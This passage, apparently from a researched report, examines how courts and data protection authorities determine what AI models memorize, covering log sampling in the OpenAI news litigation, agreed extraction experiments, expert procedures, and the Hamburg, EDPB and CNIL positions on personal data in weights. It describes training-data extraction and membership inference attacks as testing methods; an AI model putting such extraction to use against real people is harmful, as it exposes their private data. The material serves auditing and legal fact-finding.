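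There is also a statistical argument for her decision. If OpenAI handed over only the conversations its search had found, the publishers would need to know how many it had missed. If someone read 3,000 of the discarded conversations and found nothing relevant, as many as one in a thousand could still be relevant, or 20,000 in the whole sample, many times more than the publishers expected to find in total. To show that the search had missed fewer than about 200, someone would need to read 300,000 conversations and find nothing relevant. Planting a few hundred known article passages in the logs and counting how many the search found would have taken less work and protected users better.

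OpenAI's expert eventually found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, and OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about 1.2 per million conversations. If the sample is representative, the true rate is probably between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 per million, allowing for chance variation. This supports OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare for any one user, but it would still mean about 12,000 cases in ten billion conversations. The count also depends on how long a passage must be to qualify as verbatim, and it doesn't measure how many articles are in the weights but were never requested.

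The publishers deny that the sample is representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those they had chosen, and redacted so much of the rest that the logs became unusable. Missing conversations bias the rate only if they differ from the ones that remain, and even if half of all verbatim outputs were lost, the true rate would be only double the very small measured one. The redactions may matter more, because news articles are full of names, and a program that removes names from a conversation can break an exact match with the article.

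The dates of the logs also matter, because OpenAI at some point added a filter to block regurgitation. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before that filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs should better show what the model did without the filter.

The parties also fought over the training data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court then ordered a "sandbox", a single, tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could inspect the data on OpenAI's laptops. The News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI could search the data all along and had already done so. They base this on the second deposition of an OpenAI employee, which Judge Wang ordered after finding him unprepared for the first.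 *OpenAI Witness Was Unprepared In IP MDL Depo, Judge Finds* (Varona, 2026) gives her reasons. If the allegation is true, the publishers spent many months repeating searches whose results OpenAI already had. A court can reduce this risk by asking a developer at the outset to state under oath which searches it has already run.

### What an agreed experiment would look like

In all these disputes, each side tested alone and then attacked the other's test. English patent courts follow a more orderly procedure, set out in Practice Direction 63 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Suppose a company wants to show that following an old recipe produces a crystal that a rival has patented. Before it can rely on an experiment done for the litigation, it must send the rival a notice stating the fact it wants to prove and giving full details of the experiment. The rival has 21 days to say whether it admits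 the fact, and can ask to watch the experiment repeated. If the fact is still in dispute, the company needs the court's permission and directions. Patent judges have also addressed the problem of the failed prompts, by generally requiring a party to disclose the preliminary trials, called work-up, behind an experiment it relies on.

No court appears to have used a full experiment of this kind to decide what an AI model contains. The parties in *Concord* came closest when they agreed on a confidence level and an expected rate before drawing the sample. For a dispute over whether a model contains the lyrics of twenty songs, the steps could be these:

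1. Agree on the question. "Do the weights contain at least fifty consecutive words of any of these songs?" is a usable question. "How often do users get these lyrics?" needs the logs.
2. Fix the version. The developer deposits a copy of the weights with a neutral custodian and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The parties also settle the decoding procedure and the number of runs, and leave out web search and filters.
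3. Collect prompts from both sides. No prompt may contain the words it is supposed to recover, but otherwise neither side can veto the other's.
4. Choose controls. Twenty similar songs written after training ended show how much the model can guess. Twenty texts that everyone accepts the model has memorized, such as national anthems, show whether the test can find anything.
5. Appoint a neutral operator, who runs every prompt and keeps every output, including the failures.
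6. Write the scoring rule as a program that finds the longest matching run of words, and run it on all sixty texts.
7. Write down what each possible result will mean, and have both sides sign it.

| Anthems found? | New songs found? | Disputed songs found? | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The weights contain those passages |
| Yes | No | No | These prompts recover nothing; the burden of proof decides |
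| Yes | Yes | Either | The model can guess such text, or the controls were in the training data; repeat with better controls |
| No | Either | Either | The test doesn't work; no finding |

Leaving the scoring rule until later caused problems in *Concord*. The publishers complain about exact lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Van Keulen had to order separate counts for positive results, disputed results, outputs that safeguards had blocked and other harmless outputs, and she acknowledged that the categories were partly subjective. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing three years after the lawsuit began, the trial judge said she still couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

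The English rules don't require the last step, although a notice that states the fact to be proved comes close to it. Rival scientists who register a joint study in advance do something similar. The last step is the hardest to obtain, because a developer can run the whole test privately first and refuse to sign if it dislikes the result. A judge can reduce that advantage by requiring each side to disclose its earlier tests, or by ordering the experiment despite an objection and warning that a refusal to cooperate may count as evidence.

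### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Developers have real secrets, and courts mostly protect them by limiting who may see them. In *Concord*, van Keulen let Anthropic restrict two training datasets and its most detailed usage figures to the other side's lawyers and approved experts. She refused that restriction for users' prompts and outputs, giving them a lower level of protection, but let Anthropic replace users' names with codes if it kept a key.

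Limits on access can exclude the people who know most. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, visual artists wanted to show confidential material, including source code, to a University of Chicago professor who had developed tools that artists can use to "poison" or protect their work against AI training. The court refused in July 2025. internetcases' *Court bars expert from accessing AI source code* explains that the judge thought the professor might use what he learned, even unintentionally, in tools designed to interfere with the defendants' models. The artists could also find another expert, such as one of his former students, whom a court had approved in a related case.

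The risk was a reasonable concern, but the argument could exclude almost anyone who studies how models fail. In a field this small, a few rulings that accepted it could leave claimants with experts who have less experience or closer ties to the industry. An agreed experiment avoids much of this problem because the professor would not need to see the weights or code. He could write prompts and propose controls, and the operator would run them on the developer's premises and release only the outputs and scores.

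A developer that sees the prompts first could train its model to fail on them, so it must deposit the weights before the parties exchange prompts. The deposited model must also be the one in dispute. The music publishers say that Anthropic added copyright safeguards only after they sued, while Anthropic says it already had safeguards and later strengthened them. In either case, a test of the current product would not show what users could get in 2023. The hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the deposit, but not that the developer deposited the right file. To check that, the operator can rerun some prompts from old logs with random sampling turned off and see whether the outputs match those of an undisputed copy. If there is no such copy, the operator can check that the old responses are at least probable under the deposited model.

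A claimant can also manipulate the test, for instance by choosing controls so obscure that no model could guess them. The best protection is to let the other side nominate half of the controls.

The computing would cost about $600, plus the operator's fees and the cost of hosting an old model. This assumes sixty texts with ten prompts each and a thousand runs per prompt, or 600,000 outputs, at 100 tokens per output and $10 per million tokens. The News Plaintiffs, by contrast, count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in their attempts to get evidence from OpenAI. Some of those disputes concerned questions that no experiment on the weights could answer, such as how often users had received an article. But a claimant who can't afford two years of discovery could probably afford an experiment, provided that the court settles the terms quickly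 and makes the developer supply the model.

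## Joint statements, concurrent evidence and court-appointed experts

By the time a judge looks at a technical dispute, each side has usually run its own tests and has results to defend, so it may be too late for them to agree on an experiment. Courts can still find out what the experts disagree about by making them write down their differences, questioning them together, or appointing an expert whom neither side hired.

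### Writing down the disagreement

Under rule 35.12 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, a judge can order opposing experts to meet. They normally do so after exchanging written reports, without the lawyers present. Afterwards they write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They don't need their clients' permission to sign it. Neither side can mention the discussion itself at trial unless both agree, so an expert can try out a concession without having to defend it in court. David Grant, a judge who worked on the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), calls the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case".

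A joint statement can show that two experts who seem to contradict each other are answering different questions. For the two very different figures for how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B has memorized, an imaginary joint statement might look like this:

| Point | Experts' position | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the book beats the control text? | Agreed: 68.5% | Already settled |
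| How much can a tester generate word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage? | Agreed: 12.3% | Already settled |
| Is a newer book by the same author a fair control? | Disputed | A further test with other controls |
| How many attempts are realistic? | Disputed | The judge, because it depends on the legal question |

The judge now has one legal question to answer and one inexpensive test to order.

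But the statement covers only what the parties ask about. In the Getty trial the experts agreed on almost everything, but nobody had asked them to find out whether the model had memorized any of Getty's photographs. Experts can also sign a sentence that each of them reads differently. "The model does not store the book" might mean that the weights contain no text file, or that nobody can recover a passage from them. It would be safer to require the experts to name the measurement behind each agreed point.

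There is some experimental evidence that exchanging reasons makes experts more accurate. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (2015), Wong, Aharoni and colleagues asked scientists to work out the probability that the defendant in an invented theft case had used a certain stairwell. Twelve scientists with doctorates answered separately, then exchanged their reasoning anonymously. After two rounds, all twelve had the correct answer. In a larger experiment with 580 scientists, 88% of the answers given without the panel's help were wrong. But the twelve had no clients, and the problem had a provable answer. An expert whose client could lose millions may be slower to change position, especially on a question of judgment.

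### Questioning the experts together

At an ordinary trial, lawyers question one expert at a time. In concurrent evidence, or hot-tubbing, the opposing experts testify together and the judge leads the discussion. The practice began in Australia's Competition Tribunal and spread to the Supreme Court of New South Wales, where months could pass between the testimony of the claimant's expert and the defendant's, and judges were worried about partisan experts. English judges tried it informally and ran a pilot in Manchester from 2010. Formal rules followed in 2013.

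The Civil Justice Council quotes an account by Mr Justice Ryder of a session in *Re Baby X* (2011), a case about the care of a disabled child:

1. The court drew up an agenda of topics from the experts' reports and discussions, and the lawyers contributed to it.
2. The three experts took the oath together.
3. The judge took one topic at a time and asked each expert the same questions.
4. The experts added to their own answers and commented on each other's.
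5. The lawyers could then question each expert on that topic.

Ryder wrote that the experts finished in four hours, when he might have expected their evidence to fill two days.

In a dispute about memorization, one expert might say that a long prompt had revealed the passage to the model. The other could reply at once that the same prompts had failed on control texts, and the judge could ask the first expert to explain why. At an ordinary trial, that exchange might be spread over several days and depend on a lawyer remembering to ask. The judge can also ask both experts what result would change their minds, which helps them begin to design an agreed experiment. In *Concord*, Judge van Keulen narrowed a dispute over sample size in much this way by questioning both sides' experts.

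The Civil Justice Council's review is the main study of how concurrent evidence has worked in England, and it rests mostly on opinion. Its working group interviewed people who had used the procedure and searched databases for cases, which ranged from disputed signatures to *Streetmap v Google*, a competition case about online maps. It also sent surveys to about fifty judges, of whom 14 replied, and received replies from 33 lawyers and 51 experts. The surveys were aimed at people who had experience of the procedure, and those who liked it may have been more willing to answer.

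According to the law firm Stewarts, the review concluded that hot-tubbing improved the quality of expert evidence, focused it on the disputed issues, saved court time and helped judges decide. The working group did not randomly assign similar cases to hot-tubbing and ordinary questioning, or check judges' findings against known answers. Its conclusions therefore reflect participants' opinions of the procedure and don't establish whether judges got more answers right. *Hot-tubbing*, by Elliott, finds little evidence that the procedure has cut costs. In *Time to empty the tub?*, Locke (2016) came to question its effectiveness after a recent trial.

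Concurrent evidence may also fail in some cases. A fluent expert can dominate a slower but better-informed one, and one side may have more experts in the room. The judge also has to understand the subject well enough to lead the questioning. The Civil Justice Council reports that hot-tubbing is more common in arbitration, and suggests this is partly because parties may choose arbitrators for their technical qualifications. A milder procedure is to hear the experts one after another on each issue before moving to the next. This keeps the competing answers close together without requiring the experts to debate. HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017) explains that the revised English rules distinguish this procedure from true concurrent evidence.

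### Bringing in someone new

If the judge still can't follow the dispute, the court can appoint its own expert. Such experts do quite different jobs:

| Role | What the court receives | Can the parties question this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert (US, Rule 706) | Findings, often given as testimony | Yes, before and at trial |
| Technical advisor (US) | Explanations, sometimes in private | Only if the judge allows it |
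| Special master (US, Rule 53) | Recommended findings or rulings on matters the judge delegates | They can object, and the judge reviews the objections |
| Court expert (Germany) | A written report, usually | Yes, at a hearing |
| Assessor (England) | Advice, sometimes with a written report | No |

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge can appoint an expert at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The expert must agree to serve and report any findings to both sides. Each side can cross-examine the expert and still call its own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets.

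Technical advisors and English assessors can speak more freely because they are not witnesses. But the losing side may never learn that a judge relied on a mistaken explanation. Some American judges have reduced this risk by recording their conversations with an advisor and disclosing them to the parties.

German courts normally settle disputed technical facts by appointing an expert. The court sets the question, chooses the expert and tells the expert which facts to assume. If the parties agree on an expert, the court must appoint that person. Either party can challenge the expert for bias on the same grounds it could use to challenge a judge, comment on the report and have the expert explain it at a hearing. The court can order a second report if the first is inadequate. A report by an expert hired by one party counts only as part of that party's argument, but the court must address serious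 contradictions between that report and the court expert's.

German judges don't have to appoint an expert in every technical case, and the Munich chamber refused to appoint one in the Suno case. A developer that wants a court expert in Germany should therefore present a specific objection, ideally supported by test results.

### Why American judges rarely do it

For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, just over half of them only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could help in some types of case.

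The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty said that few cases needed such unusual help, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties produce the evidence. Fourteen said it was hard to find a suitable person, and 14 said it was hard to pay one. Thirteen said that judges often realized too late that they needed help, and 11 said that judges didn't know the procedure well. The survey is old, but Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed as an expert in a patent case, still described appointments as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

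Only six of the 66 judges who had appointed an expert reported trouble finding a neutral one, because many turned to people they knew. In 41 of the 66 cases, the judge chose someone without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge used personal or professional contacts. Some asked friends to serve. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this had done harm, but they doubted that such networks would reliably produce well-informed and unbiased experts. They note that researchers have seen similarly informal recruitment in Germany.

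One of their cases shows what an appointed expert can add. Opponents of a planned school for children with disabilities said that the site lay on an earthquake fault. Eminent experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled against the opponents, who had the burden of proof, but he reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger. The expert helped most by identifying the missing measurement, and a court expert in an AI case could do the same where a developer has refused access to the weights.

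### A professor compares two programs

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1991), a federal court in New York considered whether one piece of software contained a copy of another. Computer Associates sold a mainframe scheduling program with a component called Adapter that let it run on different operating systems. A programmer who left for Altai took Adapter's source code and used it to write about 30% of a similar component, Oscar. Altai's managers learned of this when Computer Associates sued. They locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts without it.

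The court awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the first version of Oscar. The harder question was whether the rewritten version was still a copy. With both sides' consent, Judge George Pratt appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, as the court's expert. Davis helped him compare the programs at several levels:

- **Code.** The rewritten Oscar had almost no lines in common with Adapter.
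- **Parameter lists**, the information that parts of a program pass to one another. A few were similar.
- **Services requested from the operating system.** These overlapped, but both programs had to work with the same operating systems.
- **Overall organization.** This was similar too, but so simple and obvious that the similarity proved little.

Pratt ruled that the rewritten version did not infringe. On appeal, Computer Associates objected to his reliance on Davis. The appeal court upheld the ruling in 1992. It held that judges may use expert help to compare programs, since lay observers are unlikely to understand software, and that Pratt had still made the decision himself. It also set out a test that courts still use for software, in which the court divides the program into levels, removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, and compares what remains.

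Cecil and Willging cite Davis's appointment as an example of unusually broad authority, because it let him suggest changes to legal doctrine as well as explain code. This was less of a problem because he did so openly and both sides could respond. It would be a serious problem if a judge in an AI case asked an expert whether a model "contains a copy" and the expert chose a definition without saying so. Cooper and Grimmelmann's four-part definition and the functional test that Lemley and Cooper propose can give opposite answers for the same weights. The judge should ask the expert for the measurements that each definition requires, then choose between the definitions as a matter of law.

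Comparing models is also harder because nobody can tell whether a model contains *Sandman Slim* by reading its weights, whereas Davis could read both programs. An expert in his position would have to run extraction tests, so the court would need to order access to the model as well as appoint the expert.

### Four scientists and 27,000 lawsuits

In the 1990s, American women filed thousands of lawsuits claiming that silicone breast implants had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. By October 1999, more than 27,000 cases had gone to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who managed them before trial. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) examines his attempt to get one neutral answer to the scientific question the cases shared.

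A defendant had suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer thought it would be expensive and the science was moving too fast. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began setting up panels of their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers feared these would be used to exclude their experts, so they asked Pointer for a national panel. This time the defendants objected, but he granted the request in May 1996.

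Pointer appointed six people to find the experts. They spent six months talking to hundreds of scientists by phone and more than 100 hours searching databases for conflicts of interest. They ruled out anyone who had researched breast implants or taken a public position on the dispute, because choosing someone who had would appear to prejudge the answer. In August and September 1996, Pointer appointed the four experts they recommended: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist.

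He asked the four scientists whether the published research supported a link between the implants and disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their conclusions. They reported in November 1998 that they had found no good evidence of a link. Lawyers for both sides questioned them in February 1999 and again over eight days in April, on video, so that courts around the country could use the testimony.

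The questioning revealed a possible conflict of interest that had arisen after the screening. One of the scientists had asked a defendant for money to support an unrelated conference. The screening form required the scientists to report any change in their interests to the people who had selected them, but it didn't cover what to do once that group had finished its work. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to disqualify the scientist and withdraw the report. He refused because he found the work unbiased and his own instructions ambiguous, but he let the plaintiffs cross-examine the scientist at length about the possible conflict, which might not have happened with a confidential advisor.

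The panel took more than three years and cost almost $1 million, and the parties paid over $1 million more for lawyers to represent the four scientists. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones appointed four technical advisors, who sent him separate written reports in about four months at a total cost of roughly $76,000. His proceeding covered only about seventy cases, so it cost around $1,100 per case, compared with about $75 per case for Pointer's panel if the lawyers' fees and all 27,000 cases are counted.

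Hooper and colleagues report that both panels' conclusions were consistent with those of independent scientific panels that later examined related issues. That is better evidence of accuracy than a survey showing that participants were satisfied, though the later panels reviewed much of the same research. The report also seemed to encourage settlements. But the videos were still being edited in March 2001, almost two years after the scientists testified.

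California Healthline's *Silicone Implants* reports that Diana Zuckerman, of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, objected that Pointer's panel could conclude only what the published research allowed. This limit matters even more for AI models, because the published research may not cover the model in dispute. A panel on memorization would need to run tests, whereas Pointer's panel reviewed literature.

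The lawsuits over implants also shared one general question, but whether a model contains a particular novel has to be tested separately for each model and book. A panel would be most useful to the hundred or more AI copyright cases if it settled how to choose controls, count near misses and report error rates. A neutral operator could then apply those methods to each work.

### Experts who don't know who is asking

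All these appointments depend on a judge. In blinded selection, either party can get an independent opinion by itself. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the idea, describes how it works:

1. A lawyer tells an intermediary what qualifications the expert needs and supplies a file of facts.
2. The intermediary finds a suitable expert who is willing to testify for either side.
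3. The expert reads the file and writes an opinion without knowing who asked for it.
4. The lawyer sees the opinion and decides whether to use it.
5. If the lawyer does, the expert testifies, and the intermediary certifies how it chose the expert and that it consulted only one.

Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested how persuasive such experts are. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two experts. For some jurors, one expert was blinded. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found negligence. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called that expert. Starting from 46%, that would raise findings of negligence to about 63% if the patient's expert was blinded, or lower them to about 30% if the doctor's was. A blinded expert also moved damages by more than $100,000.

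The evidence that blinded experts deserve their greater credibility is weaker. Wong and colleagues ran an experiment with 580 scientists, telling some that they were working for the prosecution, some that they were working for the defence, and others nothing. They found modest signs of bias towards the hiring side, but blinding did not improve accuracy. Most of the scientists got the problem wrong, and blinding can't fix a mistake in reasoning about probability. It may help more where the main danger is experts choosing a method that favours their side.

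The rule that a party may consult only one blinded expert is essential. Suppose each expert is correct 80% of the time. A party that is right will then get a favourable opinion 80% of the time and a party that is wrong 20% of the time, so a favourable opinion multiplies the odds that the party is right by four. Without the rule, parties could secretly try several experts and show the court only a favourable opinion. Robertson, who proposed blinded selection, calls this practice "expert mining". If parties could try up to five experts, a party that is right would almost always get a favourable opinion, but so would 67% of those that are wrong, and the opinion would multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

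Even with that rule, a party can drop an unfavourable blinded opinion and hire an ordinary expert, usually without the court finding out. An AI developer could also accidentally reveal its identity to the expert, for instance by supplying internal engineering documents that no claimant would have. The intermediary should therefore give the expert a neutral question, such as "Which of these passages can you recover?", and only materials that both sides possess.

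### Deference, schools of thought and industry ties

None of the AI rulings described so far relied on a court-appointed technical expert, although the Delhi court had its two friends of the court. In a student article on AI copyright class actions, Chang urges judges to appoint special masters with technical expertise to help with dense disputes over evidence and early questions such as whether a developer used a work at all.

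Critics worry that a judge who appoints an expert will adopt the expert's answer. One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". Of 58 judges who described a result, 51 said it was consistent with the expert's advice and two said it was not. But judges typically appoint an expert because the other evidence is missing or evenly balanced, so the expert's opinion is likely to tip the result. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judge added that the expert's opinion had not been the only or the most important factor. Cecil and Willging also cite a laboratory study in which mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than a party's expert.

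A judge can also disagree with an appointed advisor. In Oregon, the court's epidemiologist generally thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had used sound reasoning and methods, but Judge Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds. Deference is a problem mainly when the expert is wrong and nobody can show it. If a court expert hands over the prompts, outputs and controls, the losing side has a chance to find and demonstrate any error.

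An expert with no financial ties can still belong to one side of a scientific argument. Jasanoff, in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, criticizes the use of appointed experts and panels as a formula that overlooks how contingent the production of scientific evidence is. Someone must decide which studies to do and what to measure before a neutral panel has anything to read. In AI, an expert used to greedy decoding might honestly report that a model had memorized little, while a colleague who used repeated sampling would find much more. Pointer's question about whether reasonable scientists might disagree is a partial remedy, because experts must describe views they don't share to answer it. A court could also appoint two experts from different schools and ask them for a joint statement.

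Industry ties are harder to avoid. Many of the people with the most experience of large models work for AI companies, used to, or depend on them for funding or computing power. Others have taken a public position on memorization. If a court adopted the breast implant panel's rule excluding anyone who had researched the subject, it could not appoint Cooper or most of the other people who developed the extraction tests.

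A court could still find competent people, because the pool depends on the task. Running a published extraction test on deposited weights takes engineering skill but not a career in memorization research, so a university statistician or a computer security researcher could probably learn to do it. The scientists on Pointer's panel also came from neighbouring fields. Interpreting a model's activations takes more specialized judgment, so a court may have to accept someone with ties, disclose those ties and let both sides ask about them. The EU has created a standing scientific panel under its AI Act, which at least lets it check members for conflicts before a dispute arises.

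## How data protection and copyright agencies have judged what models hold

A data protection authority or a copyright office can take up a question itself and answer it for a whole industry, whereas a court has to wait until someone sues and then decides between the parties. These agencies mostly work in writing. They may invite public comments, require companies to document what they have done, or inspect a company, usually without anyone cross-examining a witness.

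In Europe, the main question has been whether a language model contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain personal data, a company needs a legal basis just to store the model, and people may be able to demand that the company correct or erase their data. If the weights contain none, the GDPR covers only the training, the prompts and the outputs.

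### From tokens to Mia Müller

In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded that language models contain no personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper, draws on published research and case law. The argument runs as follows:

1. A program cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop.
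2. Training turns the relationships between tokens into numbers. The name "Mia Müller" is nowhere in the model, which has learned only that in some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (giving "Mühe", the German for "effort").
3. The model composes each output afresh and doesn't look it up.
4. The EU's Court of Justice has treated strings such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The token "ller" points to nobody, and the relationships between tokens reflect patterns of language.
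5. The weights therefore hold no information that "relates" to a person, whatever tools someone might use on them.

If this is right, nobody can demand that data be erased from the weights, and a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The fourth step is the weak one because it considers the tokens one at a time. If someone asks a model who lied in a certain court case, and the model gives each of the eight tokens in the Mia Müller sentence a probability of 0.99, it will print the sentence about 92% of the time. A file about Mia Müller relates to her even though its single letters, like single tokens, relate to no one. The Hamburg paper itself says that a library card number is personal data for anyone who can look up the holder in the library's database. A prompt could link a model's weights to a person in much the same way.

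The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that this changed the legal conclusion. It said that an output might match the training data by coincidence, and that checking requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. It also noted that the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. An extraction attack takes expertise and money, and might be illegal in Germany.

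The point about coincidence is sound, and control texts are used to deal with it. The other points are less convincing, because someone who extracts a phone number can check it by dialling, and an attack isn't always necessary, as the Munich judges later found with song lyrics.

### The European Board's threshold

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, to settle the matter because those authorities had no common position. The law gave the Board at most fourteen weeks, and it issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December.

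The Board decided that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. A model designed to provide data about people in its training set, such as one trained to mimic a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
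- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use. They should weigh the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand tougher tests than one that only a company's own staff can use.

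The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board suggests that authorities examine:

- how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data;
- whether the training limited the influence of individual records, for example through differential privacy, which adds random noise for this purpose;
- audits and code reviews that check whether the developer carried out its plans;
- reports of attack tests, including who ran them, when, how and with what results;
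- the risks that remain, and what the developer told the model's users about them.

None of these items is conclusive, and the Board warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tried. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Proving absence is difficult, and this puts the burden on the developer, which has the weights, the training data and the engineers.

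The Board put no number on "insignificant". Suppose a developer tries a million prompts and obtains no personal data. It can say with 95% confidence that the rate for such prompts is below about three in a million, but at a billion prompts a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 disclosures. The risk to any one person may also differ greatly from the average. A model might readily reveal one person's address and nobody else's, just as Llama memorized *1984* but little of most books. A developer that tests a random sample of names could easily miss that person.

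### Why the two bodies disagreed

Hamburg and the Board disagreed despite citing the same experiments, the 2021 extraction of training data from GPT-2 and a 2023 study that extracted data from commercial models. They also cited the same paragraph of a 2016 Court of Justice judgment about IP addresses. Hamburg relied on the paragraph's exclusion of unlawful or disproportionate means, while the Board relied on the word "insignificant".

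| Question | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| What should an authority examine? | Tokens and the relationships between them | What someone could get out of the model |
| When does information relate to a person? | When it points to that person, as an identifier does | Whenever the link exists, even if only software can reveal it |
| Whose efforts count? | Mainly those of an average user acting lawfully | Those of the developer and anyone else reasonably likely to try |
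| Who has to prove what? | Nobody, since no language model stores personal data | A developer that says its model is anonymous must show it |

The first row matters most because once Hamburg had decided that tokens can't relate to anyone, no extraction result could have changed its conclusion. The Board's approach leaves the answer open to evidence, which makes it better for a field where extraction methods keep improving.

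Others had taken positions between or beyond these two. The law firm VISCHER says in *Language models with and without personal data* that identifying someone depends on the prompt, and that whether anyone is likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) say in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that all large language models memorize some of their training data, and that the GDPR continues to apply after training if the memorized data includes data about identifiable people.

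### French guidance on testing

The French authority, CNIL, turned the Board's threshold into a procedure. According to Bouguettaya's *France*, it published the guidance in July 2025. An English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), is dated 5 January 2026.

The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names and exact birth dates in the training data, duplicates, unusual records, or many parameters relative to the amount of data. In most cases it must then attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. If an easy attack extracts some personal data, the developer can stop and assume that all the personal data in the training set are equally exposed, or keep testing to find out which kinds are exposed.

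In one of CNIL's examples, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports in which codes replace the patients' identities. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital may either assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract or test this with stronger attacks. How easily the reports can be extracted affects which safeguards the hospital needs.

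CNIL recognizes that a quick test can reveal memorization but can't rule it out. Tests also need to look for more than recited text. One example is a neural network that recognizes household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in its training data had a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, and an attacker could use this to work out which homes took part. The extraction tests from the copyright cases would miss this, which researchers call a membership inference attack, because the network never outputs a copy of its training data.

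CNIL accepts that a system built on a model containing personal data may fall outside the GDPR if the system's filters and access controls make extracting that data sufficiently unlikely. The provider must always run attack tests to support that claim.

CNIL also recommends that developers recheck their conclusions as attack methods improve. If someone later extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. The developer may escape blame if it had properly tested and documented its model and could not have foreseen the new attack. In serious cases, CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

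### A false murder story

People can also complain to an authority about what a chatbot says about them. ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had killed two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, relying on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

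An extraction test can't help here, because it compares an output with an original, and presumably no training document contained this story. But the Board's opinion also covers inaccurate personal data, including false statements that a model arrives at statistically. Even on Hamburg's view, Holmen could ask OpenAI to correct the output. The two views differ on whether he could also demand a change to the weights. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

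The evidence in Holmen's case was thin. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that noyb released one screenshot rather than the full conversation, in which Holmen had also asked about his brother. The Decoder's journalists could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. noyb said the story had appeared in other accounts but did not publish proof.

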